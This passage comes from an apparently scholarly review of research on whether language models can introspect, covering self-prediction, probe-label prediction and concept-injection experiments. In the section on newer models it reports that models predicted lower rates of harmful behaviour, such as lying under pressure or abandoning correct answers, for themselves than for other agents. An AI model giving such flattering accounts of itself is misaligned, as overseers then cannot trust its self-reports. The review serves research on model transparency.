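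The experiment with Claude's answers doesn't remove this worry, since a model that has changed is still more like itself than like any other model. But similarity and privileged access are partly compatible explanations. Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that a model is better at modelling itself than other models are, and attributes this to its privileged access to its own set of learned abstractions. He adds that none of these results demonstrates an introspective mechanism.

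The grammar study may be weak evidence about belief, because the probability a model assigns to a sentence is a poor candidate for something the model believes. It is more like Stich's stored grammar rule, which people can't report either. A model that can't report its sentence probabilities might still be able to report how it represents a claim about cakes.

### How demanding the test should be

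These experiments assume that introspection requires privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a weaker definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

They apply it to two reports by Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then said that its creative process had included reading the poem aloud several times. It can't read aloud, and Comșa and Shanahan think that it was imitating what human writers say. The other report was about the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. (The program divides the logits by the temperature before it applies the softmax function. At a temperature of 1, the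 cake model's logits of 3.1 and 2.6 gave "yes" a probability of 62 per cent. The probability would be 73 per cent at 0.5 and 56 per cent at 2.) At a low setting, Gemini wrote a plain sentence about elephants and judged from its style that the temperature was low. At a high setting, it wrote a much stranger sentence and judged that the temperature was high. Comșa and Shanahan count these judgements as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report.

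Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can then say correctly whether he has a fever, and his report is causally linked to his temperature, but he hasn't introspected. They propose that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation.

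They also repeated the temperature test with four newer models. Whatever the actual setting, the models nearly always called their temperature high after a request for a "crazy" sentence and low after a request for a factual one. The models were no more accurate about their own temperature than about that of other models. This clear failure is unsurprising, because temperature takes effect only after the last layer, and a model can infer it only from the resulting words. A truth representation, by contrast, is in the activations, where later steps of the computation can use it.

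The two definitions give different results when Dr. Androvna learns of her belief from her own letters. Under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, this would be introspection, because the belief caused the letters and the letters caused her report. Under Song and colleagues' definition, it would not, because her sister could read the letters just as easily. Only Song and colleagues' definition separates introspection from the grade "known only by inference", a distinction an avowal-gap theorist needs.

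### Results for newer models

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, and the results for recent models fit that description.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the largest negative result. The researchers tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Each model predicted how often it would behave that way under various conditions, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

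| What the model received, and whom the question was about | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation; itself | 0.04 |
| The exact test questions; itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions; "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions; other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |

Seeing the test questions improved the models' predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. As with people who predict their own implicit attitudes, general knowledge could explain most of the success. The only consistent effect of naming the model was to make the predictions more flattering. Given only a description of the situation, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

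On some of the evaluations, most of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to the model, so the models had distinctive behaviour of their own to predict. The larger models were not detectably better at predicting themselves, although the data do not rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour, much as Binder and colleagues had done, and the models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before it.

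Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked models a question closer to the cake case: whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. They collected thousands of such cases and trained models to say whether a given edit would alter their behaviour. The trained models also got better at a question they had not practised, about prompts containing a hint, such as a user's remark that he is pretty sure of the answer: "If the hint were removed from the prompt, would your answer change?"

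To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. In both cases, the cross-trained model did as well as the self-trained one. Their comparison covers only two small models, and they report that a 2026 study by Li and colleagues did find an advantage with hints, so the matter is open. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tested whether models could anticipate the considerations that a forecast would depend on, and found that they were at most marginally more accurate about their own forecasts than about another model's.

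Some recent results are positive. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models four tasks without any special training, such as predicting a word early in their own response or working out which of several similar questions had produced it. On average, a model did better than other models on tasks about its own behaviour, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 2 times in 100. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations instead of predictions. A model's explanation of its own behaviour helped an observer predict that behaviour more than an explanation by a model from another family did, even when the other model was stronger. The objection from similarity applies to both studies, because neither compares a model with a near-copy of itself.

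Naphade and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. These predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. No other model predicted GPT-5.2's choices, so the result doesn't test privileged access. Asking GPT-5.2 to predict a considered choice may also have led it to consider the dilemma more carefully. The researchers found that such a request spread Qwen3-32B's attention more widely over the text, and they suspect that this produces a broader analysis.

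### Predicting an answer by working it out

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism for their result, which they call self-simulation. When Llama has to predict the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount", its earlier layers may compute "Fuji", as they would if it were completing the phrase, and its later layers may then pick out the "u". This would explain why the predictions followed the model's changed behaviour, and why they failed for film reviews and stories, which are too long to work out before the first word. It could also explain why Blandfort and Pawar found so little. They point out that a single run of the model can contain a single answer, but not a rate of behaviour across many situations.

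People can do the same. Suppose someone asks a woman what letter her answer would start with if she had to name the capital of Australia. She thinks "Sydney" and says "S". Her prediction is correct because she would have answered "Sydney". A friend who knows that the capital is Canberra might have wrongly predicted "C". The woman has information about herself that her friend lacks, but she got it by thinking about Australia, not by examining her own mind. Similarly, a person who follows Byrne's rule reaches a true statement about her beliefs by considering the facts as she sees them.

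Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, use self-simulation to argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense. The model has privileged access because an observer cannot recover the simulated answer from the prompt. But it only reads a property off an ordinary computation, and it need not represent that computation as its own. They require such a representation for strong introspection, and call this second-order computation.

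Self-simulation also seems hard to reconcile with the requirement that introspection outperform any outside method that uses no more computation. An outsider who can run Llama can give it the phrase about Mount Fuji, read the second character of the output and be right nearly every time, using about as much computation. Song and colleagues cite the result of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged self-access, but a strict reading of Song and colleagues' definition seems to exclude it. Llama has an advantage only over observers who have seen some of its inputs and outputs and can't ask for more.

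### What the cake model would say elsewhere

After the cake model has said "yes" to 450°F, the researcher could ask it, "If a professional baker asked you to check a recipe that gives 450°F, would you approve it?" Suppose the model predicts that it would say no, and it does say no when she tries the baker's prompt.

If the model says that it would reject 450°F, that would be good evidence that not-p is available to it in some form. Its first answer left this content out, but an ordinary question was enough to elicit it. The model still hasn't avowed not-p. Dr. Androvna could correctly predict that she would diagnose cancer in a patient with her symptoms and go on saying that she is well. Her prediction would show that she can reach the diagnosis, and a friend could use it to press her, but she would not have accepted that she has cancer.

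The prediction would be much weaker evidence of privileged access, because any model that has learned from enough recipes could guess that a capable assistant would correct this one. A better test would use several versions of the cake model, trained on the false claim to different degrees, so that some approve the recipe and others reject it. If each version predicted its own reply better than the other versions did, general knowledge and rough similarity between the models would be unlikely explanations.

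Suppose the model predicts that it would approve the recipe, and then rejects it. The wrong prediction shows only that the model could not tell in advance how it would answer. It does not show that the contrary belief was hidden from the model, because an ordinary question was enough to elicit not-p.

A wrong prediction would be more interesting if the behaviour were not a statement. The model might predict that it would set the oven to 450°F in the code for a smart oven and then write 350°F, just as Androvna might sincerely deny that she would ever write farewell letters. This fits an avowal-gap account better, because the content guides what the model does but is missing from what it says about itself. But the prediction could be wrong for more mundane reasons. The oven setting may come late in a long program, and models are bad at predicting long responses, or the model may give whatever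 prediction agrees with its earlier "yes". The researcher should check whether the model can predict other details of the same code on which its answers and the probe agree, such as the baking time.

Neither outcome shows where the predicted answer comes from, because the hypothetical question produces new activations. If the model simulates its reply to the baker, it may retrieve 350°F from its weights and predict "no" without using the pattern that the probe detects. To test whether it does use that pattern, the researcher would have to steer the activations along the probe's direction while the model considers the hypothetical question, and see whether the prediction changes.

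A model could predict its own answers perfectly even if the probe's reading had no connection with anything it said. It could answer "yes" to every question about 450°F and correctly predict "yes" each time, while the probe still classified the statement as false.

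## Studies in which models predict labels taken from their own activations

A researcher could test whether the cake model can report what the probe reads by asking it to predict the probe's output. Of the experiments on introspection, this design addresses the question most directly, because the probe's output is the correct answer. But the model may be able to predict that output correctly without using the activations the probe reads.

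### Predicting a projection from examples

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed their method from neurofeedback, in which a person watches a live measure of her own brain activity and learns to change it. They used Llama and Qwen models and short first-person descriptions of acceptable or unacceptable behaviour. The experiment runs as follows:

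1. The researchers choose a direction w in the activations at one layer.
2. They run the model on a sentence, average the activations over its tokens to get a list h̄, and project that list onto the direction: a = w·h̄.
3. They give the sentence the label 1 if a is at least θ, and 0 otherwise. The threshold θ is the median, so about half the sentences get each label.
4. They show the model a series of sentences with their labels, which the prompt describes as scores of "the activation of your brain", and ask it to label a new sentence.

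Nothing in the prompt explains what the direction is, so the model has to work out the rule from the examples. Some directions came from a probe that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and others were principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most across sentences, and each later one captures less of the variation.

Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate with more examples, and it learned the labels from the morality probe fastest. It also predicted labels from early principal components better than labels from later ones. But it was always much less accurate than a classifier with full access to the activations, and Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of what happens inside them. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes the result similarly.

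A label that the model fails to predict does not necessarily reflect a hidden belief. The classifier can recover the labels easily because each one is defined by whether a weighted sum of the classifier's inputs passes a cut-off, whereas the model has to infer from a few hundred examples at most which of countless possible directions produced the labels. A late principal component may also have no meaning that anyone could put into words, in which case it contains nothing to believe or avow.

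### The strength of two competing answers

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantity that looks more like belief. Suppose a prompt states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital. The model learned "Paris" in training and has just read "Rome". The researchers treat its internal representations of the two answers as competing beliefs, meaning states that guide what the model does next, and measure how strongly each is present while the model reasons towards its final answer.

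To do this, they take the model's activations at one layer and one step of the reasoning, and insert them into a separate run of the same model on the words "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the activations for "x". The model then continues the text. They repeat this with several insertion points, and score the original activations h for an answer b:

ψ(h, b) = 1 if any of the continuations mentions b, and 0 otherwise

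The Belief Dominance of b is the average of these scores over all steps i and layers ℓ:

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g|·L)) Σ_i Σ_ℓ ψ(h_i^ℓ, b)

Here g is the text the model generates, |g| is its length in tokens, and L is the number of layers. If the researchers test 200 sets of activations, and 80 produce "Paris" and 50 produce "Rome", the scores are 0.40 and 0.25. The difference, BD(g, Paris) − BD(g, Rome), is 0.15, so Paris dominates. In practice, the researchers used only a band of later layers and left out steps where neither answer appeared.

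The measure behaves much as a measure of belief should. In Gemma 3 27B, the median difference was 0.45 in favour of the true answer when the prompt contained only the question, and 0.35 in favour of the false answer when that answer was asserted in the prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, the median difference fell from 0.61 to 0.21 but still favoured the true answer. When the researchers strengthened the losing answer in the activations, the output margin shifted towards it in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task.

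To test self-report, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the Belief Dominance scores into low, middle and high. They gave the model 30 labelled questions and asked it to label a new one. The model predicted the strength of the true answer and of the false answer in separate tests, so it never had to compare them. Chance accuracy was 33 per cent. Gemma was right 48 per cent of the time about the true answer and 42 per cent about the false one, while Llama was right 46 and 54 per cent of the time. On a second task, about ambiguous pronouns, Gemma scored 39 to 43 per cent and Llama scored close to chance.

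Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then added a representation of the false answer to Gemma's activations while leaving the text unchanged. Gemma predicted "high" for the false answer 47 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent. They took this as evidence that the model was monitoring its own state and not just matching patterns in the text.

However, the scores come from an earlier run in which the model reasoned its way to an answer. In the prediction test, the model reads the question and gives a number immediately, so the activations that produced the score don't occur during the test. At best, the model is predicting how its reasoning would go, much as Llama predicted the second letter of "Fuji".

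### What an outsider can work out from the words

Singh and colleagues tested whether either result requires access to activations. For the morality labels, they randomly shuffled the words "acceptable" and "unacceptable" among the sentences before training the probe. The resulting probe still defines a direction, and a system with access to its activations along that direction could in principle predict every label. But Llama's accuracy fell close to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. A larger Llama and a Qwen model did no better.

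Li and colleagues could reply that they never claimed models can monitor every direction. If a model can monitor only directions that are meaningful or along which its activations vary a lot, it should fail on an arbitrary direction. The shuffled labels therefore can't show whether a model monitors a few meaningful directions or only reads the sentences.

A test on the principal components is more damaging. Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that go into the first layer. Given as many examples as the model, these classifiers predicted the labels for the first principal component at least as well as the model did, so those labels can be predicted that well from the text alone.

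For Belief Dominance, the classifiers received even less information. Their input was the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome" or "Paris" and "Rome", with nothing to indicate that the prompt contained a false claim. The table gives the percentage of correct labels when all three labels were equally common in the test.

| Model, and the answer whose strength is predicted | The model itself | Classifier with the subject and the false answer | Classifier with the true and false answers |
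|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 47 | 49 | 50 |
| Llama, false answer | 39 | 51 | 54 |
| Gemma, true answer | 45 | 53 | 52 |
| Gemma, false answer | 41 | 50 | 48 |

The classifiers scored higher every time, although for Llama's true answer the lead was about the size of the random variation between runs. Llama's score for the false answer fell from 54 per cent in the original test to 39 per cent in this one, so the uneven mix of labels had probably raised the original score. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers detect something as simple as how often a name appears in text.

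The classifiers had an advantage, because they were trained on 450 questions and the model had only 30. Their success shows that the two names contain enough information to match the model, but not that an outsider with 30 examples could extract it. A second language model with the same 30 examples would be a fairer comparison.

The result with altered activations also has another explanation. If Gemma estimates the score from how familiar "Rome" seems, then strengthening "Rome" in its activations will raise the estimate. The experiment shows that the representation affects the prediction, but representations affect most of a model's output, so this doesn't show that the model is monitoring the representation.

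None of this proves that models lack access to these states. Singh and colleagues claim only that the published results don't require it.

### Whether avowal needs second-order computation

Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and second-order computation. In second-order computation, the report comes from a state that is about another of the model's states.

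Every layer of a model takes activations as input, so introspection must require more than that. A model that classifies a film review as negative uses its own activations, but nobody thinks it is introspecting. Singh and colleagues compare the stronger requirement to reflection in programming, where a program can use the values in its memory and also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

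Accurate reports can't establish that a model monitors its own activations. Suppose a simple rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. It could be right nearly every time, and the state it reports would cause the report, but the rule would only be detecting size and printing a fixed sentence. Singh and colleagues would want to see that the supposed monitor responds to other relevant kinds of abnormality, that the model uses it, for example to hedge its answers, and that it tracks the abnormality itself and not just the size of the activations.

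An avowal-gap account doesn't need the second-order condition. A person can avow not-p by asserting it, and a small child with no concept of belief can say that the biscuits are in the tin. Nobody would call her belief unconscious just because she can't represent it as a belief. If Ann said sincerely, "I'm going to die of this", she would be avowing her belief even if she had formed no thought about her own mind. So a model could fail the second-order condition and still be able to avow everything it believes.

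Mellor would disagree, since for him a conscious belief is one that a person believes she has. But if a model had no second-order states, all its beliefs would be unconscious on his view, including those it routinely states correctly. The lack of second-order states would then not distinguish the cake model's contrary belief from its other beliefs.

Privileged access is harder to give up, because without it the model might know only by inference that it represents the statement as false. A first-order report also needs a causal link, but the link doesn't have to be one that outsiders lack. When the cake model says that 450°F is wrong, it expresses a contrary belief only if that belief helps produce the words. So the avowal-gap theorist has to show whether the truth representation contributes to the report, but it doesn't matter whether the model also represents it *as* a representation.

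### Why truth is the hardest thing to test this way

Suppose the researcher repeats Li and colleagues' experiment with her truth probe. She shows the cake model a hundred statements with labels from the probe. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" has a 1 and "Spiders have six legs" has a 0. The model will soon learn that 1 goes with true statements. After that it can label a new statement by deciding whether it is true, just as people usually answer a question about what they believe by considering the facts. If the probe agrees with the facts on 950 statements out of 1,000, this method gives the right label for those 950, and the model need not use the truth representation.

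The model's predicted label might still depend on its truth representation, since the model may compute its answer about whether spiders have six legs from the same activations that the probe reads. High accuracy is possible whether or not the label depends on that representation.

For truth labels, the outside predictor has to be another language model, trained broadly enough to predict whether a sentence is true. A classifier trained on input embeddings wouldn't expose the problem, because the embeddings of a sentence's words may be a poor guide to its truth, and the classifier could fail where any such model would succeed.

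The informative statements are the 50 on which the probe and the facts disagree. A model that answers from the facts will get all 50 wrong, one that guesses will get about 25 right, and one that uses the truth representation could get them all right. The examples in the prompt also have to include some disagreements, because otherwise nothing in them would show that the score means anything other than "true". The outsider should be given the same examples, in case the probe's errors follow some visible pattern, such as rejecting sentences with large numbers.

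But a model can also be mistaken about the facts. If it takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia and the probe labels that statement "true", the model can predict the label from that opinion, without examining its activations. The researcher therefore has to compare the probe's output with the model's own answer as well as with the facts.

| Statement | The facts | Model's answer | Probe | How the model could get the label right without the truth representation |
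|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | False | True | True | By giving its own view |
| The usual oven temperature for a cake is 450°F | False | True | False | By using general knowledge about baking |
| A statement of the ideal kind | False | False | True | By neither method |

If the cake model answered 0, or correctly predicted that it would reject the baker's recipe, that would show that a question can elicit the contrary content. It would not show that the truth representation produced the answer.

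In the ideal test statements, the probe disagrees with both the facts and the model's answer, but the most likely explanation for such a disagreement is that the probe is wrong. A researcher could get round this by creating the disagreement herself. She could plant the claim about 450°F firmly enough that the model uses it when writing oven code, then train the model to answer "no" when asked about it directly. If the code still contained 450°F and the probe's output were still "true", the code would be independent evidence that the probe was right. If the model then predicted the label 1 for the statement when informed outsiders predicted 0, it would probably be drawing on the representation that the probe reads.

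Another approach is to test a property that can't be worked out from facts about the world. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett and colleagues, 2025) does this, and Singh and colleagues consider it the best-controlled positive result of its kind. Two GPT-4o models were trained to choose flats, holidays and other goods for 100 imaginary people, using randomly chosen weights for each feature. The models' reports of the weights correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from models without this training had almost no correlation with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense did not help in guessing them. However, the trained models may have been recalling a stored fact about their preferences rather than observing a choice as they made it. Truth is also harder to assign at random than preference weights, because a model already has knowledge that bears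 on almost any statement.

In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) removed clues from the text by having models repeat one fixed sentence while trying to raise a hidden score. However, they were testing control over internal states rather than reports of them. With truth probes, they found significant effects in only 8 of 40 tests.

### Ratings that describe the state after the question

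Even with the right statements, asking may change what the probe reads. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this for four emotional or motivational states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters hold 100 conversations each. After every reply, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was, and then removed the question so that it couldn't affect the rest of the conversation. They took each probe's reading over the reply before the question, and again just before the model gave its rating.

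The ratings were only weakly related to the earlier reading. When that reading rose by one standard deviation, the rating rose on average by 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the state, compared with 0.09 to 0.33 for the later reading. The question moved the probe's reading by a median of about 3 standard deviations, compared with its value at the start of the next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply, which mentions no feelings, moved it just as far.

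Steering a model along a probe's direction changed the matching rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the models seem to use these directions when they choose a number. But the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32. For example, a model's "happiness" rating might follow its interest probe more closely than its wellbeing probe. Larger models' ratings were no more specific to the matching probe.

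The closer match after the question may be partly an artefact, because the later reading comes from the same position in the text as the rating, and the probe may be partly detecting the number the model is about to give. Martorell and Bianchi also studied moods rather than truth, and a model's assessment of a fact about baking may be more stable than its apparent happiness.

Researchers could easily run the same check on the cake model. If the probe's output were "false" while the model read the statement but "true" by the time it said "yes", the answer would conflict with the earlier output because the model had changed its assessment, not because it held a contrary belief as it spoke.

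## Concept-injection experiments

In most tests of introspection, the text gives the model some clue to the state it is supposed to report. Concept injection removes that clue, so nobody could work out the right answer from the prompt. The researcher adds the activation pattern for a concept while the model reads a prompt that never mentions the concept, then asks whether the model notices anything.

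### How the experiment works

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the experiment in 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, as follows:

1. To make a vector for "bread", he gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He then subtracts the average activations for 100 other words in the same request.
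2. He tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and that he will do so on half the trials.
3. He asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. On injection trials, he adds α times the vector to the residual stream at the same layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. On sham trials, he adds nothing.
5. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the reply. The trial is a success if the reply is coherent, claims to detect a thought and names the right concept, and if the claim doesn't come after the first mention of the concept.

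The order matters because steering a model towards a concept makes it more likely to mention that concept. Suppose a researcher injects "love" and asks what the model is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then complete the sentence with "love". The report would be accurate even if the model had recognised nothing about its state before the last word. A push towards "love" doesn't by itself favour "yes" over "no", so Lindsey treats an early "yes" as indirect evidence that the model has registered something about its own state, though he says he has not demonstrated this directly.

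Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and the best strength, α = 2. Opus 4 did about as well and the other models did worse. The nine models gave no false alarms in 100 sham trials. When the injection was too weak, Opus 4.1 usually denied noticing anything. When it was too strong, the concept took over the reply. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

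One failure resembles an avowal gap but is weak evidence of anything like a hidden belief. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The reply denies the injected thought, then shows its influence by mentioning the ocean. But steering makes "ocean" a likely word whether or not the model detects the injection.

Lindsey also tested some simpler explanations of the successes. To check whether the injections made the model more inclined to say "yes" to anything, he asked it 20 other questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections didn't increase its "yes" answers. He also checked whether the model was claiming to detect a thought as an excuse to talk about the concept. When he invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still succeeded 18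 per cent of the time. Random vectors worked less well than concept vectors, leading the model to report an injection on only 9 of 100 trials even at a much greater strength.

Lindsey cautions that he used few prompts and that the vectors may have meanings for the model besides the intended word. He also notes that such injections don't occur in training or ordinary use, so the results may not carry over to natural states. He says many details in the replies, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense", may be invented. He ran the experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so his rates don't cover later Claude models. The main follow-ups used open-weight models, whose activations any researcher can change.

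### Why the usual answer is "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used 500 concepts to study how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. They found two groups of features, components of the activations that researchers can isolate and switch on or off. "Gate" features promote the answer "no" by default. "Evidence carrier" features, in the layers just after the injection, respond to the injected vector and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, which act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends on later layers and largely separate mechanisms.

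The model's reports of injected concepts reflect more than a push towards "yes". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions, so that one injection was the exact opposite of the other. In 23.3 per cent of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times. This could not happen if detection depended only on how far a vector pointed in a single "yes" direction.

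The default "no" seems to come partly from training. The researchers suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts much as they learn to refuse requests, so they removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent of injection trials, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The share of injection trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent.

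In signal detection terms, the model's sensitivity (d′) was about 1.81 after the removal. Its earlier d′ is uncertain because there were no false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate was 1 in 1,000, d′ was already about 1.85, and the removal only lowered the model's criterion for answering "yes". If the rate was 1 in 100, d′ was about 1.09, and the removal both lowered the criterion and made the model better at telling injection trials from sham ones. Either way, most of the model's earlier denials reflected a very strict criterion.

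The ability to tell injection trials from sham ones also seems to come from training. Before any chat training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not one had been injected. Macar and colleagues then followed another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through its stages of training. After it had learned to imitate good answers, it still reported injections less often on injection trials than on sham ones. It reported them more often on injection trials, by 9.8 percentage points, only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the researchers ran that kind of training with the preferences shuffled, the difference almost vanished.

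### A signal that rarely reaches the answer

A strict criterion for reporting can hide almost everything a model detects. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed a fixed first exchange, and asked about the concept only after stopping the injection. The model could therefore detect the concept only through what its attention steps retrieved from the earlier text.

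With a plain question, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. An experimenter who read only the answers would have seen "no" nearly every time and might have concluded that the model had no access to the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the prompt. It explained how a model could retrieve information about its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent.

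The model also did better with some prompts that lacked the explanation. Without any document, it distinguished injection from sham trials with 68 per cent accuracy when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". With meaningless filler text of the same length as the explanatory document, accuracy rose to 84 per cent. In Llama 3.3 70B, however, the explanatory document cut accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. Nobody could have predicted from first principles which prompt would work best, so researchers need to try a wide range of prompts before they can call a state "not elicitable".

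The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer's activations to show which words they make most likely. Around layer 60 of 64, "yes" had a probability close to 100 per cent on injection trials, but this fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The result suggests that the model's near-constant "no" wasn't due to a lack of information. However, a high probability of "yes" near the end doesn't amount to an unspoken avowal, since later layers can revise a provisional result.

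Their control questions leave some doubt about what the information was. Injection hardly affected answers to obvious questions. But on questions that trip people up, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it raised the probability of a wrong "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under some prompts this exceeded the effect on the question about injection. Part of the shift may therefore reflect a general increase in uncertainty. The problem can be worse for small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that, before any special training, injection increased "yes" answers just as much on factual questions whose answer was plainly "no", so a general shift toward "yes" accounted for the whole apparent effect.

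### Knowing that something happened but not what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the original experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models. They argue that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but not what it was. The rates below are percentages of injection trials. Lederman and Mahowald counted only intelligible replies, and their ranges run from the worst layer to the best.

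| Study and model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms on sham trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0 |
| The same, with the refusal direction removed | 63.8 | 24.1 | 7.3 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3 235B | 3.6–53.9 | 1.3–13.9 | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7 | 0.7–12.9 | 0 of 50 |

"Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses. Its other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. One would expect a model with partial access to the concept to guess related words instead, mistaking "violin" for "music" more often than for "soup".

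Detection and naming also respond to different changes in the experiment. When the researchers had the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation, naming improved by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often but, for injections in the later layers, mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects an anomaly and then guesses at its content, and that continued steering sometimes pushes the guess towards the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, which they read as saying that people genuinely detect an anomaly and then invent an explanation of its content.

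Even the evidence for detection is fragile. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on settings where it reported injections in itself clearly more often than in another model. At one of these settings, it still claimed 29 per cent of the time to detect feeling as though it had hands, and it answered "yes" on 16.3 per cent of trials to an absurd question about someone injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate for the real question, so some effect remains, but a "yes" in such an experiment is weaker evidence of detection than the absence of false alarms on sham trials suggests.

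Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found better identification when they gave their model a list of concepts and used the logit lens to read its choice at layer 62 of 64. Under the most favourable prompt, the reading matched the injected concept 99.9 per cent of the time for "programming" and 89 per cent for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". The signal weakened in the last layers. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may have left traces that made one item on the list more likely, without the model recognising them as traces of an injection. The readings are relevant to unavailability because they show that information about the concept was present late in the model's computation, but they don't show that it reached the answer or that the model was ready to assert, unprompted, what the concept was.

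*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asks a model where in the text an intervention occurred as well as whether it occurred. Asking for the position avoids some of the difficulties above, because a general inclination to say "yes" can't produce the right answer.

### Manipulation by prompt alone

A model that reports an anomaly may not be reporting on its activations specifically. To test this, Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which they changed only the text. For instance, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with sushi and that everything it wanted to say related to sushi. If the model monitors interventions on its activations, it should not report one in these trials.

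When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injected thought" or "no injected thought", it reported an injected thought on none of the sham trials, 10.9 per cent of the real injection trials and 48.5 per cent of the gaslight trials. The gaslight figure may be less damaging than it looks, because a reader who has just learned that he is obsessed with sushi could reasonably pick "injected thought" if he had only those two choices.

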